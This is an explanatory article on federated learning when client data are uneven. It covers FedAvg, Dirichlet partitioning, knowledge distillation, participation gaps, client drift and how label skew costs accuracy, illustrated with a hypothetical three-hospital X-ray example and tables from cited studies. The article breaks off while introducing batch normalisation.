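# Generalisation from uneven client data in decentralised learning, and why distillation and shared predictions give inconsistent results

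## Training a shared model on data that stays with its owners

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without any of them handing over their data. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and shares only what that training produces, usually the updated parameters (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts). In the standard arrangement, a central server combines these contributions and sends the result back. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with a focus on phones, where the data are photographs and typed messages. In medicine, many patients may share a disease, but their records lie in separate health systems that cannot easily pool them, as Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026) point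 out in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*. The European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for using health data across borders, is now testing a federated design, according to *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*.

In a hypothetical example, three hospitals want a model that classifies chest X-rays as showing pneumonia, tuberculosis or a tumour. Hospital A, a city hospital, has 6,000 images, nearly all of pneumonia. Hospital B, a chest clinic, has 3,000, most of them of tuberculosis. Hospital C, a cancer centre, has 1,000, mostly of tumours. Each hospital could train a model on its own images alone (local-only training), but Hospital A would then have hardly any tuberculosis images to train on.

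The hospitals first need a definition of a good shared model. Let w stand for the model's parameters, n_k for the number of examples at client k, and n for the total. The loss on one example is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and F_k(w) is the average loss over client k's own examples. McMahan and colleagues look for the w that minimises

F(w) = Σ_k (n_k / n) · F_k(w)

Here the weights are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. With these weights, the sum equals the average loss over all 10,000 images, as if they were stored in one place. The weighting also gives small clients little influence. *FLamby* (Cyffers, Grimberg and colleagues, 2022) includes a real heart-disease dataset prepared for federated experiments, in which four hospitals hold 303, 261, 46 and 130 patients. The third hospital gets 6% of the weight, so a model can fail there and still score well on F.

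### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues' method, federated averaging (FedAvg), lowers F in repeated rounds:

1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current parameters.
2. Each of these clients trains on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch, and moves on to the next batch, passing over its whole dataset a set number of times.
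3. Each client returns its new parameters. The data stay put.
4. The server averages what it receives, weighting each client by n_k, and the average opens the next round.

If one parameter starts a round at 1.0 and comes back as 1.4 from A, 0.8 from B and 0.2 from C, the server sets it to 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.10. Hospital C's value changed the most, but because its weight is 0.1, it lowered the result by only 0.08. A also trains more before each average is taken. With batches of 50 and five passes over the data, A makes 600 updates per round and C makes 100.

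If every client made only one update, using all its data, the average would equal a single step of ordinary training on the pooled images. FedAvg loses this exact match because its clients train for longer between averages. They do so to reduce communication, since phones compute quickly but upload slowly. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, the longer local training cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. However, the clients' models can move apart between averages, which can reduce accuracy when their data differ.

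The common starting point in step 1 is essential. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits, each network on its own 600 images, then averaged their parameters. When the networks had started from different random values, the averaged model performed badly. When they had started from the same values, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. However, both sets of 600 were random samples of the same digits, so this result may not hold for hospitals that see different diseases. FedAvg is still the baseline in biomedical work, according to the review *Safeguarding biomedical AI*.

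### How the clients' data differ

If someone dealt out all 10,000 X-rays at random, each hospital would hold a sample from the same distribution. Statisticians call such data IID, short for independent and identically distributed. Client datasets from different distributions are called heterogeneous, or non-IID. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) sorts the differences into label, feature and quantity skew. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) uses a finer scheme that also covers differences in what a label means. Both papers use P_k(x, y) for the distribution of inputs x and labels y at client k.

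Label skew means that P_k(y), the mix of classes, varies between clients, as it does between the three hospitals. Avent and colleagues give the example of kangaroos, which live only in Australia or in zoos. Quantity skew means that some clients hold far more data than others.

With feature skew, P_k(x | y) varies between clients, so the same class looks different from one client to the next. Differences between scanners are a common cause. The retinal images in *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026) came from hospitals in different regions and varied with the imaging device, the patients and the clinical protocol. The size of the effect is hard to predict. Cyffers and colleagues found strongly different colours in tissue slides from two hospitals, but no significant difference in brightness between lung scans from four manufacturers' scanners.

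The last kind is the hardest for a shared model to handle. Hospital A might record "pneumonia" from the image alone, and Hospital B only after a laboratory test. The same image can then have two different labels, each correct by local rules, so P_k(y | x) varies. No single model can match both hospitals' labels, and Avent and colleagues conclude that tailoring the model somewhat to each client may be essential. Label skew has a similar but milder effect. An ambiguous shadow is more likely to be tuberculosis at B than at A because B sees more tuberculosis cases.

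### Simulating uneven clients with a Dirichlet split

Few researchers can experiment with real hospitals, so most divide a public labelled dataset among simulated clients. A Dirichlet split is one of the most common ways to do this. The Dirichlet distribution generates random lists of proportions that add up to one. For each client, the experimenter draws a list, say 70% class 1, 20% class 2 and so on, and fills the client's dataset to match. A single number, α, controls how uneven the proportions are, and a smaller α makes them more uneven.

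The table shows how this affects a client with 1,000 images from ten classes. The figures are averages calculated directly from the distribution, with α applied to each class separately.

| α | Images in the client's largest class | In its second-largest class | In the other eight together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 116 | 110 | 774 |
| 1 | 293 | 193 | 514 |
| 0.1 | 665 | 212 | 123 |

At α = 100, every client has close to 100 images of each class. At α = 0.1, a typical client has many images of one class, a moderate number of a second, and very few of the rest. The largest class differs from client to client.

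Papers define α differently, which makes their results harder to compare. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses the table's convention. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) divides α among the classes, so with ten classes its α = 1 corresponds to the table's bottom row. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) takes one class at a time and divides its examples among the clients in Dirichlet proportions, so clients end up with different amounts of data as well as different classes. The same α can therefore produce different degrees of skew, even between 0.1 and 0.5, a range that the survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) describes as generally highly skewed.

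All three recipes leave the images unchanged. They can imitate hospitals that specialise in rare conditions, the use described in *FedAgain* (2026), but every simulated hospital has the same scanners and labelling rules. *FedAgain* therefore recommends adding realistic image faults to the simulation. Cyffers and colleagues go further and argue for using data that real institutions collected separately, because some causes of variation are hard to reproduce artificially and others may be unknown.

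### Knowledge distillation

Knowledge distillation is an alternative to averaging parameters for passing on what a model has learned. One model, the student, learns to match the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed the method in its usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, to compress a large model or a group of models into a small one.

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits z_i into probabilities q_i:

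q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a teacher model computes logits of 6 for pneumonia, 3 for tuberculosis and 0 for a tumour from an X-ray. At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. At T = 3 they become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The order is the same, but the gap between tuberculosis and tumour is now large enough to affect the student's training. A soft label is the full list of probabilities, while a hard label is only the predicted class, here "pneumonia".

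When the true labels y are known, the student usually learns from both sources. Freire, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, give the loss in a form equivalent to

L = (1 − λ) · CE(y, s(1)) + λ · T² · KL(t(T) ‖ s(T))

where s(T) and t(T) are the student's and the teacher's probabilities at temperature T. The first term, cross-entropy, penalises the student for giving the true class a low probability. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels. The factor T² is there because raising the temperature shrinks the teacher's influence on each update by roughly that amount. On images without labels only the second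 term remains, and the student has nothing but the teacher to go by. At very high temperatures, matching the probabilities amounts to matching the logits directly, provided that each model's logits average zero on every image.

Hinton and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits show how much information soft labels can carry. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a small one made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large network's soft labels, it made 74. They then removed every image of a 3 from the small network's training data. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after they corrected a single number that had made it too reluctant to answer "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's soft labels for other digits. But the large network had trained on all ten digits, whereas Hospital A's model has hardly seen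 tuberculosis, so its soft labels cannot be expected to describe the disease as well.

### What clients exchange, and with whom

*A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) divides methods by what clients share. Clients can share data, which in practice means synthetic examples because the real ones must stay private. More faithful examples help the other clients more but may also reveal more. Clients can also share parameters, as in FedAvg, or knowledge, mostly in the form of predictions from which other models learn by distillation. From here on, "result-sharing" means this exchange of predictions. It differs from federated analysis, which *Federated learning frameworks* describes as merely combining the results of analyses run at each site.

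Sharing predictions instead of parameters has practical advantages. FedAvg requires every client to use the same network design, because parameters from differently built models can't be sensibly averaged. Li, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Distillation*, count this among FedAvg's main drawbacks. Predictions can be compared between any two classifiers with the same list of classes. The messages can also be smaller. One of McMahan and colleagues' digit networks has 1,663,370 parameters, whereas predictions for 5,000 images in ten classes come to 50,000 numbers. In the usual scheme, however, the clients must make predictions on the same inputs, so they need a shared set of non-private reference data.

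*Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) notes that a server is common but optional. In peer-to-peer learning, each client exchanges parameters or predictions directly with a few neighbours. No central copy of the model exists, but the clients' separate models can gradually come to agree.

The number of clients also matters. Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-device learning, with up to ten billion phones or other small devices, from cross-silo learning, with roughly 2 to 100 organisations. A phone typically joins when it is idle, charging and on free wi-fi, will probably take part only once, and may drop out before the round ends. Since phones tend to charge at night, the time of day affects which countries' data enter a round. Organisations such as hospitals are nearly always available and can take part in every round, so they are better suited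 to methods that store information about each client.

Joint training does not guarantee a better model than training on local data alone. Cyffers and colleagues compared the two on real medical data. Some federated methods did better on kidney scans and skin images, but the results showed no benefit on tissue slides, lung scans or brain scans. The limited number of rounds may have hurt the federated methods' performance. Shao and colleagues warn that exchanging predictions may also perform poorly when the data are highly non-IID.

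In the example of the three hospitals, B's model has learned about tuberculosis from thousands of images, which could help A when its first tuberculosis patient arrives. But B's model may also have learned the look of B's scanner. Its training data contained very few images of tumours, yet if it receives one, it will still divide its probability among the three diseases and may put most of it on tuberculosis. A student model can't determine from that one soft label whether the prediction is reliable. The question for any such scheme is therefore when one client's knowledge will help another rather than mislead it.

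## What it means for a shared model to generalise

To find out whether joint training has helped, the three hospitals must test the shared model on images it has not seen. These could be next month's X-rays from the same hospitals, or X-rays from a fourth hospital that took no part in training. A model may pass one test and fail the other. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, distinguish these tests by treating the clients as a random sample. Clients are drawn from a large population, and each client's examples are then drawn from its own distribution.

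### Two gaps

Suppose K clients take part in training. Let ℓ(w; x, y) be the loss on one example, Q the population of clients, and E an expected value. Three average losses matter:

F_train(w) = (1/K) Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_i ℓ(w; x_ki, y_ki)

F_seen(w) = (1/K) Σ_k E_{(x,y)~P_k} ℓ(w; x, y)

F_new(w) = E_{c~Q} E_{(x,y)~P_c} ℓ(w; x, y)

F_train covers the training examples, F_seen covers new examples from the same clients, and F_new covers examples from clients drawn afresh. Every client counts equally here, though Yuan and colleagues also allow other weights. The two gaps are the differences between neighbouring lines:

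out-of-sample gap = F_seen(w) − F_train(w)

participation gap = F_new(w) − F_seen(w)

The out-of-sample gap is ordinary overfitting, where a model does better on its training examples than on new ones. The participation gap is the extra loss for clients that contributed no data, and it is zero if all clients share one distribution. The idea of a population Q suits millions of phones, the case Yuan and colleagues had in mind, better than it suits a city hospital, a chest clinic and a cancer centre, because it is hard to say what population these three are a random sample of.

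Measuring both gaps requires a three-way split of the data. The experimenter sets aside some clients entirely, then some of each remaining client's data, say 20% in each case, and trains on the rest. Most earlier studies set aside either only clients, which mixes the two gaps together, or only data, which leaves new clients out of the test.

Yuan and colleagues applied the split to four image tasks and two text tasks. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, with one client per writer. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, which the researchers divided among artificial clients. The table gives accuracy in per cent after federated training, so each gap is a fall in percentage points.

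| Task | Training data | New data, same clients | New clients | Out-of-sample gap | Participation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, digits only | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| EMNIST, digits and letters | 91.8 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.5 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 14.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 42.6 | 3.0 |
| Shakespeare, next character | 58.8 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
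| Stack Overflow, next word | 26.4 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The participation gap appears in all six tasks, but it is the larger of the two gaps only for the digits. On CIFAR-100, accuracy falls by 45.6 points between the training data and new clients, and only 3.0 of those points come from the change of client. When Yuan and colleagues pooled the participating clients' data and trained one model centrally, participation gaps of 0.4 to 4.3 points remained. Parameter averaging therefore can't be the main cause, and combining the clients' models differently would probably not remove the gap.

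As more clients participated, accuracy on non-participating clients rose and the participation gap tended to shrink. Part of this improvement could come from having more data, so the researchers also ran a test on EMNIST digits with the total amount of data held fixed. The setups ranged from 5% of clients supplying 128 images each to 80% supplying 8 each. Accuracy was higher with many small contributors, for both participating and non-participating clients.

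### Why a split by class can hide the participation gap

EMNIST digits can be grouped by the person who wrote them, so Yuan and colleagues could compare this natural split with an artificial one. They pooled the digits and divided them among new clients using a Dirichlet split. The new clients differed more in their mix of classes than the real writers did, yet the participation gap was much smaller.

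The reason becomes clear when the gap is written as a sum over all possible examples:

participation gap = Σ_(x,y) ℓ(w; x, y) · [ P_Q(x, y) − (1/K) Σ_k P_k(x, y) ]

P_Q is the distribution of examples across the whole population. (For continuous data the sum becomes an integral.) The bracket compares the population with the participants taken together, so the gap can vanish even when the participants are very different. After a Dirichlet split, a client with only 7s has 7s by many different writers, so a moderate number of such clients covers nearly everything a new client could hold. Under the natural split, however, a new writer's handwriting is not in any participant's data.

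Yuan and colleagues supported this explanation by estimating the entropy of each client's data, a measure of how varied the data are. The average entropy was 48 nats (a unit of information) for the artificial clients and 44 for the real writers. They also devised a more realistic way to build clients, called semantic partitioning. A pretrained network groups similar images within each class, and an algorithm then matches groups across classes, so that one client might get slanting 3s and slanting 7s. The participation gap reappeared with this method, which they also used to make the CIFAR clients in the table.

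Holding out clients is therefore not enough if their data are no different in kind from the training clients' data. *Federated Learning via Meta-Variational Dropout* (2025) held out 30 of 130 clients on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and reported accuracy for both the held-out and the training clients, which is more than most studies do. But its clients differed in their classes and amounts of data, so the result may be weak evidence of how a model would perform at a hospital with an unfamiliar scanner.

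### What the theoretical bounds add

A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on a gap. Wang, Long and Mao (2025), in *Generalization in Federated Learning*, bound both gaps at once. They assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1, that chance draws the clients independently from one population, and that each has n training examples. In their proof, every participating client has a twin that could have taken its place, and a coin toss decides which of the two trains. Further coin tosses decide which examples each client trains on. The expected difference between F_new and F_train is then at most

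√(2 · I_clients / K) + √(2 · I_examples / (K·n))

I_clients is the mutual information between the finished model and the first set of coin tosses, or how much somebody could learn from the model about which clients took part. I_examples is the same quantity for the training examples. The first term limits the participation gap and disappears when all clients share one distribution. If nobody can tell from the model who took part, it must do about equally well on participants and non-participants. (Formal privacy guarantees therefore also limit the gaps.)

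If every coin toss can be recovered from the model, I_clients = K · log 2, and the first term becomes √(2 log 2), or about 1.18. Since the loss can't exceed 1, the bound is then vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out. Wang and colleagues trained networks with FedAvg on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 10 to 50 participating clients. Versions of the bound that use only the model's losses came out below 1 and close to the measured gap, which is tight by the standards of the field. But these bounds don't predict the gap in advance. Estimating their information terms took dozens of training runs per setting, along with losses on held-out examples and held-out clients, and the gap can be calculated directly from those losses.

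*Heterogeneity Matters even More in Distributed Learning* (Kavian, Chor and colleagues, 2025) studies a single round of training, after which the server takes a plain average, and considers only participating clients. For support vector machines, a classical kind of classifier, its bound on the out-of-sample gap gets smaller as the clients' data become more different. Its experiments, some with neural networks, show the same pattern. An earlier experiment had found the opposite, but it used different numbers of communication rounds at different levels of skew, and the result reversed when Kavian and colleagues held the number fixed.

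None of this means uneven data is good for accuracy. A model that gets 40% of its training images and 41% of new ones wrong has a gap of only one percentage point, but it is far less useful than a model with error rates of 5% and 10%, which has a gap of five points.

Filatrella, Thobaben and Skoglund (2026) give the most general of these results in *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning*. They allow any number of levels, such as regions, hospitals and patients, and measure how far the trained model tends to move when one item at one level is swapped for another. They assume that the loss changes at most in proportion to the change in the parameters, rather than that the loss is bounded. For losses between 0 and 1, their bound implies the main bounds of both 2025 papers. They checked it only on a simple problem, averaging numbers from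 normal distributions, where the true error is known. With equal variance at each of L levels, their formulas put the bound at roughly √(2L) times the true error, or twice the true error when the only levels are clients and examples. The bound scales correctly with the amount of data but not with the number of levels.

An older approach is based on a model's capacity, roughly the range of functions it could fit. *Federated Ensemble Learning with Progressive Model Personalization* (2026) uses this approach for a large shared network with small client-specific parts. Filatrella and colleagues point out that classical capacity measures fail to explain why networks with far more parameters than training examples generalise at all. For now, hospitals have to measure their gaps to know them.

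### Four ways in which results can be inconsistent

Both gaps are averages, so they can stay the same even when the results being averaged change a great deal. Those results may vary between clients, classes, training rounds, datasets or experimental settings.

Variation between clients is the easiest to overlook. In this invented example, each hospital tests two shared models on its own new patients and compares their accuracy, in per cent, with that of the model it trained alone.

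| Hospital | Trained alone | Shared model 1 | Shared model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (6,000 images) | 80 | 84 | 90 |
| B (3,000 images) | 80 | 84 | 88 |
| C (1,000 images) | 80 | 84 | 74 |
| Plain average | 80 | 84 | 84 |
| Average weighted by data | 80 | 84 | 87.8 |

Both shared models average 84%. The first helps every participant, but the second leaves Hospital C six points worse off than if it had not taken part. The second model looks clearly better when the average is weighted by the amount of data, as in FedAvg's objective.

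Accuracy can also vary widely across clients in practice. On the Shakespeare task, the participation gap was 0.3 points, but Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy among participating clients ranged from 38.4% at the 5th percentile to 68.4% at the 95th. On EMNIST digits, the 5th-percentile accuracy was 100% for participating writers and 91.7% for new ones. Some of this difference may be noise, since a writer with twelve test digits scores 91.7% after one mistake. Yuan and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the distribution across clients as well as the mean.

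When clients hold different classes, whether joint training is better than training alone can depend on the test. Suppose that all of one client's digits are 7s. A model trained only on them soon learns to answer "7" to everything. It scores close to 100% on the client's own test images, but 10% on a test with equal numbers of all ten digits. A shared model that gets 90% of every digit right is about ten points worse than the local model on the first test and 80 points better on the second. If the client will only ever meet 7s, the local model is the better one, although it has learned almost nothing. If other digits will turn up, as tuberculosis patients eventually will at Hospital A, the balanced test is more informative. Accuracy over all classes combined can also be misleading. Only about a tenth of the hospitals' X-rays show a tumour, so a model that misses every tumour could still be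 right on roughly 90% of the pooled images.

Accuracy can also rise and fall during training. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2020), in *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution*, trained a species classifier on photographs from the iNaturalist website, divided by location among 135 clients. They compared plain FedAvg with a version that uses momentum, in which the server carries over part of its earlier updates.

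| Rounds | FedAvg | FedAvg with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.0% | 47.2% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| 5,000 | 48.7% | 45.0% |

An experimenter who stopped training at 2,500 rounds would recommend momentum, but one who stopped at 5,000 would advise against it. Reporting each method's best round doesn't solve this problem if the experimenter picks that round using the test set, because real clients have no such test set.

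Finally, a method may work on one dataset and not on another. Hsu and colleagues gave more weight to examples whose class is rarer at the client than in the population. With momentum and 100 clients per round, this raised accuracy on landmark photographs from 65.0% to 65.9% after 5,000 rounds. On species photographs divided by user, where they had also evened out the clients' sizes, it lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 56.2%. With 50 clients per round, it also lowered accuracy on the landmarks, from 64.8% to 63.2%. Differences this small may be partly due to chance, but there is no reason here to expect the same result elsewhere.

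The degree of skew also matters. Hsu and colleagues measured it on a scale from 0 to 2 by adding up the absolute differences between a client's class proportions and the population's. The client with only 7s would score 1.8. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy was close to that of central training when the clients were similar, but fell substantially at scores of about 1.7 to 2.0. The two collections of real users' photographs scored 1.83 and 1.94, partly because no user photographs more than a fraction of the 1,203 species or 2,028 landmarks. A method's success at mild skew is therefore weak evidence that it will work on collections like these.

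### How narrow the evidence is

The systematic review by Freire and colleagues covers 51 studies of federated distillation with shared reference data, published between 2020 and 2025. All 51 report gains over parameter averaging.

The experiments are small. Among the 48 studies that state the number of clients, the median is 10, and only five studies use more than 50. Yet two-thirds of all 51 studies are about phones and other small devices, where real systems may have millions of clients. MNIST appears in 17 studies, CIFAR-10 in 14, CIFAR-100 in nine and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, in eight. At most two studies use data on the scale of ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs. Freire and colleagues warn that even weak teachers can do well on digits such as those in MNIST, and that the studies with harder images found substantially smaller gains.

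Many groups, using different designs, got distillation to beat FedAvg on uneven data, so the effect is unlikely to depend on one team's code. The gains are also larger when the data is more skewed, at about 1–3% for α = 1 and about 8–30% for α = 0.1 or below. This fits the idea that distillation avoids some of the harm that skew does to averaging.

The published record can't show how often distillation fails. Researchers who invent a method choose the datasets, data split and baselines, and they tend to keep working on the method until it beats those baselines. If it never does, they may not publish. The review also leaves out almost all preprints, which might include some of the failures. Outside distillation, Cyffers and colleagues published cases in which joint training brought no benefit.

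The size of the advantage is also unclear. Some of the 51 studies compare their methods with FedAvg alone and others with a range of recent methods, so a "gain" means different things in different papers. Their values of α run from 0.01 to 100, and no study separates the effect of α from that of the number of clients. Freire and colleagues judged the results too dissimilar to pool into one estimate. Only 11 studies released their code, which makes it hard to rerun them all under common conditions.

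Most of the studies report overall accuracy as their main result, which can rise even when accuracy falls for some clients, as it did for Hospital C. About 38 of the studies also rely on Dirichlet splits, which nearly erased the participation gap on EMNIST. Only three evaluate feature skew, which a new scanner or a new writer introduces.

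## How averaging model parameters loses accuracy on uneven data

In the studies that Freire and colleagues reviewed, distillation's gains over FedAvg grow as client data becomes more skewed, perhaps partly because FedAvg itself does worse. FedAvg's best-known weakness on uneven data is client drift, in which each client's model moves during local training towards the parameters that suit that client's data.

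### Client drift with two clients

Suppose that a model has one parameter, w, and that two clients with equal weight have the losses

F_1(w) = ½(w − 0)²  and  F_2(w) = 2(w − 10)²

Client 1's loss is lowest at w = 0 and client 2's at w = 10. The average of the two losses is lowest at w = 8, where their slopes, w and 4(w − 10), sum to zero. This joint optimum is closer to 10 because client 2's loss has four times the curvature, so it rises four times as much over the same distance from its minimum.

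Suppose FedAvg starts a round at 8 with a step size of 0.1. The slopes there are 8 for client 1 and −8 for client 2, so the first local step takes client 1 to 7.2 and client 2 to 8.8. Their average is still 8. The slopes are now 7.2 and −4.8, so the second step takes the clients to 6.48 and 9.28, with an average of 7.88. The moves no longer cancel because client 2's slope shrinks faster than client 1's as each client nears its own optimum.

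Each local step covers 10% of client 1's remaining distance to 0 and 40% of client 2's remaining distance to 10. After K steps they have covered the shares s_1 = 1 − 0.9^K and s_2 = 1 − 0.6^K, and over many rounds FedAvg settles at

w = 10 · s_2 / (s_1 + s_2)

| Local steps per round (K) | s_1 | s_2 | FedAvg settles at | Distance to that point left after each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 8.0 | 75% |
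| 5 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 6.9 | 33% |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 5.3 | 6% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 0% |

With one step, the clients' influence on the average is in the ratio 1 to 4, the same as their curvatures. With unlimited steps, each client reaches its own optimum and the server averages 0 and 10, so the result no longer reflects how steeply each client's loss rises with error. At w = 5, client 2's loss is 50, up from 8 at the joint optimum, while client 1's is 12.5, down from 32.

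More local work makes FedAvg converge in fewer rounds. Starting from 0 with one local step per round, it needs 16 rounds to come within 0.1 of the joint optimum, 8. With 20 local steps, it converges to 5.3 instead, and comes within 0.1 of that value in two rounds. Charles and Konečný (2021), in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning*, proved that for quadratic losses like these, local training is equivalent to ordinary training on a different loss, which is easier to minimise but has its minimum in a different place. Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, worked out how large the resulting error can get. If the curvatures lie between 1 and 4 and the slopes at the joint optimum have a typical size of 8, complete local training misses that optimum by at most 3. The two-client example misses by exactly 3, so it is a worst case.

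If both losses had the same curvature, s_1 and s_2 would be equal and FedAvg would find the right answer with any number of steps, even though the optima differ. *Empowering Federated Learning with Implicit Gossiping* (2024) gives such an example, with optima at 0 and 100. FedAvg finds the correct value of 50 when both clients take part equally often, but can end up far from it when one is available more often than the other.

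Unequal numbers of updates have a similar effect. Hospital A's model already gets a larger weight, and it also moves further before averaging because it makes six times as many updates per round as Hospital C's. *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping* (2026) describes a correction that divides each client's movement by its number of steps before averaging. For example, suppose two clients have equal weight and equal curvature, optima at 0 and 10, and a step size of 0.1. If the first makes one step per round and the second makes six, FedAvg settles at 8.2 instead of 5. The correction brings this to 4.4, which is much closer but not exact, because later steps are shorter than earlier ones. Hsu and colleagues dealt with the imbalance by having every client train on the same number of examples per round, sampling from large datasets and repeating examples from small ones.

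When all clients use the same settings and take K local steps, the error on quadratic losses grows roughly in proportion to the step size times K − 1, so gradually shrinking the step size can remove it. *Local Adaptivity in Federated Learning* (2021) shows that shrinking the step size no longer removes the error if clients differ in step size or number of steps.

Drift is only one source of error. *FedVARP* (2022) separates it from the noise of training on small batches and from the error caused by having only some clients take part in each round. With commonly used step sizes, missing clients add more error than drift does, which matters most when the clients are phones.

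### Zhao and colleagues' bound

Neural networks have millions of parameters and no simple formula for where FedAvg settles. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, instead bounded how far FedAvg's parameters can move from those of a model trained centrally on the pooled data. Let d_m be that distance after round m, T the number of local steps per round and η the step size. Then

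d_m ≤ Σ_k (n_k / n) · a_k^T · d_(m−1) + η · Σ_k (n_k / n) · D_k · Σ_(j=1 to T−1) a_k^j · g_j

The first part of the bound carries over the distance from the previous round. The factor a_k equals 1 + η · Σ_i P_k(y=i) · λ_i, where λ_i limits how quickly the gradient for class i (the slope with respect to all parameters at once) can change as the parameters change. Since a_k is at least 1, the bound allows existing differences to grow each round. This fits McMahan and colleagues' finding that averaging works badly when networks start from different random values.

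The second part adds the new divergence from the current round. D_k is the measure of label skew, from 0 to 2, that Hsu and colleagues also used:

D_k = Σ_i |P_k(y=i) − P(y=i)|

Zhao and colleagues call D_k the earth mover's distance. The last factor, g_j, is the largest gradient for any single class in the central model, j + 1 steps before the average. With the same starting point and T = 1, both parts are zero, which is correct because averaging after a single step matches central training.

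The bound grows exponentially with T, so it is too loose to predict the actual distance between parameters, and that distance does not translate directly into lost accuracy. The bound also covers only label skew, because the proof assumes that each class looks the same at every client. It does not apply to hospitals that have the same mix of diseases but different scanners, where every D_k is zero and the formula would give no divergence.

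### How much accuracy label skew costs

Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss of accuracy. They divided three training sets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and recordings of ten spoken keywords) evenly among 10 clients, with either one class or two per client. The table gives the loss in percentage points compared with central training on shuffled data.

| Data per client | Batches | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Keywords |
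|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class | small | 11.3 | 51.3 | 54.5 |
| One class | large | 6.5 | 37.7 | 43.6 |
| Two classes | small | 1.8 | 15.6 | 15.1 |
| Two classes | large | 2.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

FedAvg nearly matched central training when the clients held random samples. The largest accuracy losses are mainly of historical interest, because they came from small networks trained from scratch in 2018 with a single class per client, which is the most extreme label skew possible.

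Five passes over the local data reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 37.1 points, about as much as the 37.7 points lost with one pass. This is consistent with the two-client example, which had nearly reached its limit after 20 steps, because one pass over a client's 5,000 images in batches of 100 already takes 50 steps.

Zhao and colleagues then varied the distance D_k, keeping it the same for all ten clients in each experiment. As D_k increased, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell slowly at first and then sharply.

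| D_k | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0 |
| 0.36 | 80.9 |
| 0.72 | 80.2 |
| 1.08 | 78.2 |
| 1.44 | 73.8 |
| 1.62 | 69.1 |
| 1.764 | 54.4 |
| 1.8 | 44.0 |

A client with only one class scores 1.8. If its 5,000 images include ten of each of the other nine classes, it scores 1.764. Accuracy falls ten points between 1.764 and 1.8, the last step in the table. Judging by this table, a few examples of each missing class improve accuracy considerably, which is why Zhao and colleagues proposed giving all clients a small shared dataset.

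Small networks still lose accuracy when their parameters are averaged across clients with uneven data. *Prediction-space knowledge markets for communication-efficient federated learning on multimedia tasks* (2025) reports that FedAvg with a simple convolutional network reached only about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1.

Accuracy losses can be much smaller on naturally divided data. In *The Non-IID Data Quagmire of Decentralized Machine Learning*, Hsieh, Phanishayee and colleagues (2020) collected 736,005 photographs of 42 kinds of mammals from Flickr and made each continent a client. Oceania held 92% of the kangaroos and Africa 72% of the zebras, after adjusting for the number of photographs per continent. FedAvg was 3.2 points less accurate than central-style training on shuffled photographs. But FedAvg did no better than guessing in a face-recognition test where no person appeared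 at more than one client.

### A separate fault in batch normalisation

Hsieh and colleagues found that some networks lose accuracy even when the clients average after every step, so drift can't be the cause. The affected networks all used batch normalisation, a common component that keeps the numbers inside a network on a steady scale. During training, it subtracts the current batch's mean from each internal signal and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. During testing, it uses estimates of the overall mean and standard deviation instead.

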